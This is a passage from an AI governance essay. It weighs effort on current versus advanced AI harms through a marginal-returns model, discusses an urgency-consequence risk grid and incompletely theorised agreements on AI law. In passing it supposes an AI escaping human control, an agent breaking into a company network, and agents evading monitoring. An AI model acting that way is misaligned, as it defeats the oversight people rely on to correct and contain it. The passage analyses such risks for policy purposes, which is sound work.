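Here *a* is the rate at which effort reduces harm from advanced systems. The rate for current systems is 0.2, so each unit of effort removes about 18 percent of the remaining harm, which is a smaller amount each time.

The government should put each bit of effort wherever it removes the most harm. It has found the best split when a little more effort would achieve the same on either side:

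$$10a\,e^{-ax} = 0.2\,e^{-0.2(10-x)}$$

To minimize total harm, a government should divide its effort between current systems and advanced AI so that a little more effort on either would reduce harm by the same amount. Economists call this the rule of equal marginal returns. If the returns differed, the government could reduce total harm by moving some effort to the area with the higher return. If one area still has the higher return after receiving all the effort, it should keep all of it.

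When effort works equally well on both harms, so that *a* is also 0.2, all ten units should go to advanced systems. After ten units, the harm from advanced systems is still 1.35, more than the harm of 1 from current systems with no effort spent on them. Current systems would receive effort only if the government had more than about 11.5 units.

The answer changes when effort on advanced systems works much less well.

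| Rate for advanced systems (*a*) | Units for advanced systems | Units for current systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.005 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.002 | 0 | 10 |

At a rate of 0.01, a twentieth of the rate for current systems, about 6.2 units should go to advanced systems. At 0.002, advanced systems should get nothing, although their expected loss is still ten times that of current systems. In the first row, effort on advanced systems works so well that little harm is soon left to remove there, and the government can put the remaining effort into current systems.

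When *a* is 0.01, an even split does almost as well as the best one, removing 1.12 units of harm rather than 1.13. Putting all effort into advanced systems removes 0.95, and putting it all into current ones removes 0.86. But if *a* is 0.2, the even split removes only 7.0 units, while putting everything into advanced systems removes 8.6. A government that must choose between these two options without knowing which rate is right should put everything into advanced systems if it thinks the higher rate has more than about a 9 percent chance of being true.

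That result is the example's strongest support for governing advanced systems first, but it relies on assumptions that people who hold that view would have to defend. The harm has to be ten times as large, and effort must never make it worse. The example also adds the two harms together. People who think victims of unlawful decisions have a right to redress would reject that.

Even if nobody knows the rates, a funder should consider what others are already doing. Suppose *a* is 0.01 and other funders have already put five units into advanced systems and none into current ones. A new funder with five units should give 3.8 of them to current systems, because that brings the combined total to the best split. This holds even if the new funder doesn't think current harms are worse.

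A measure that addresses harms from both current systems and advanced AI can be worthwhile even if it is less effective against each than a specialised measure. If effort is already divided so that one more unit would prevent as much harm on either side, a shared measure does more good than a specialised one if it is more than half as effective against each harm. For example, an incident reporting office that is 60 percent as effective at each task as a specialised office would do 20 percent more good for the same effort.

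Returns on effort don't always diminish from the start. One official with no laboratory and no access to models may achieve nothing, while a team of 20 can test models properly. An agency with a small budget might therefore do better to concentrate on one task and leave the other to somebody else.

### Sorting risks by urgency and consequences

Qiao and colleagues also assume that governance resources and public attention are limited, but they sort situations by urgency and potential consequences instead of comparing estimates of harm. A situation is more urgent if harm already occurs often, spreads fast or leaves little time to intervene. Its potential consequences depend on how many people it could affect, how long the harm would last and whether anyone could reverse it. Combining the two judgments gives four responses.

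| | Limited, reversible consequences | Widespread, lasting consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Respond quickly and contain the harm | Test before deployment and prepare to intervene |
| **Less urgent** | Manage routinely and review from time to time | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |

For the most dangerous situations, the response includes restricting or postponing deployment and ensuring that people can take over from the system or restore an earlier version. For the least dangerous situations, ordinary quality checks and user feedback may be enough until a cluster of similar incidents or use of the system for more important work justifies a reassessment.

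The grid does not sort AI systems by capability, so an agent that breaks into a test company's network and an equally capable agent connected to a power grid could belong in different cells. A crude system that spreads false debt notices across a country might need a faster response than either. Situations can also change cells as abilities spread or safeguards improve, so officials have to reassess them regularly.

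Urgency combines facts that can support opposite conclusions, which is a weakness. An AI that could escape human control might have caused no harm so far but leave almost no time to intervene once it does. One official could call that less urgent because nothing has happened, and another extremely urgent because there would be no second chance. Qiao and colleagues set no numerical thresholds that would settle the disagreement.

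The grid is also more useful for choosing a kind of response than for deciding how much effort to put into it. It assigns long-term monitoring to gradual changes in employment, but it doesn't show whether that monitoring needs five people or 500. To decide that, an agency would still have to estimate what one more person could achieve in each cell, and tractability isn't one of the grid's two dimensions.

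### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

People who disagree about the size of the risks may still be able to agree on a law. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend what lawyers call an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. It suits disputes that nobody expects to resolve soon, but where a practical problem needs urgent action. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example.

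People with different concerns could both support limits on AI surveillance, one to protect people's privacy today and another to stop a future government from using AI to make its power permanent. Stix and Maas also suggest agreements on military AI, disinformation and how researchers should publish work that others could misuse. They argue that policymakers who see experts quarrelling in public may come to treat them as competing interest groups. In the early 2000s, a bitter public dispute over nanotechnology reduced a complicated field to a caricature. By contrast, scientists who agreed to oppose missile defences helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

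Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements have drawbacks. They can break down without warning when circumstances change, because the parties never worked out how far they agreed. A quick deal may also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst result is an agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI", which hides the dispute without requiring anyone to do anything. Stix and Maas therefore want agreements on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

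Tokson and colleagues are more optimistic about the politics. They expect warnings of catastrophe to win over people who don't usually care about discrimination or privacy, and so help pass laws that deal with both. The message tests give this a little support, since messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest Americans. But the new supporters would also have influence over what the law contains, and they may be happy to drop the parts about discrimination.

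Even a specific agreement can leave some questions about how to divide effort unsettled. Both groups could vote for an incident reporting office and then disagree about how many of its staff should investigate fraud and how many should study agents that evade monitoring. The legislature could compromise on the first year's staffing and require the office to publish what each team found and what changed as a result. The next year's debate would at least start from evidence about what an additional investigator achieves.
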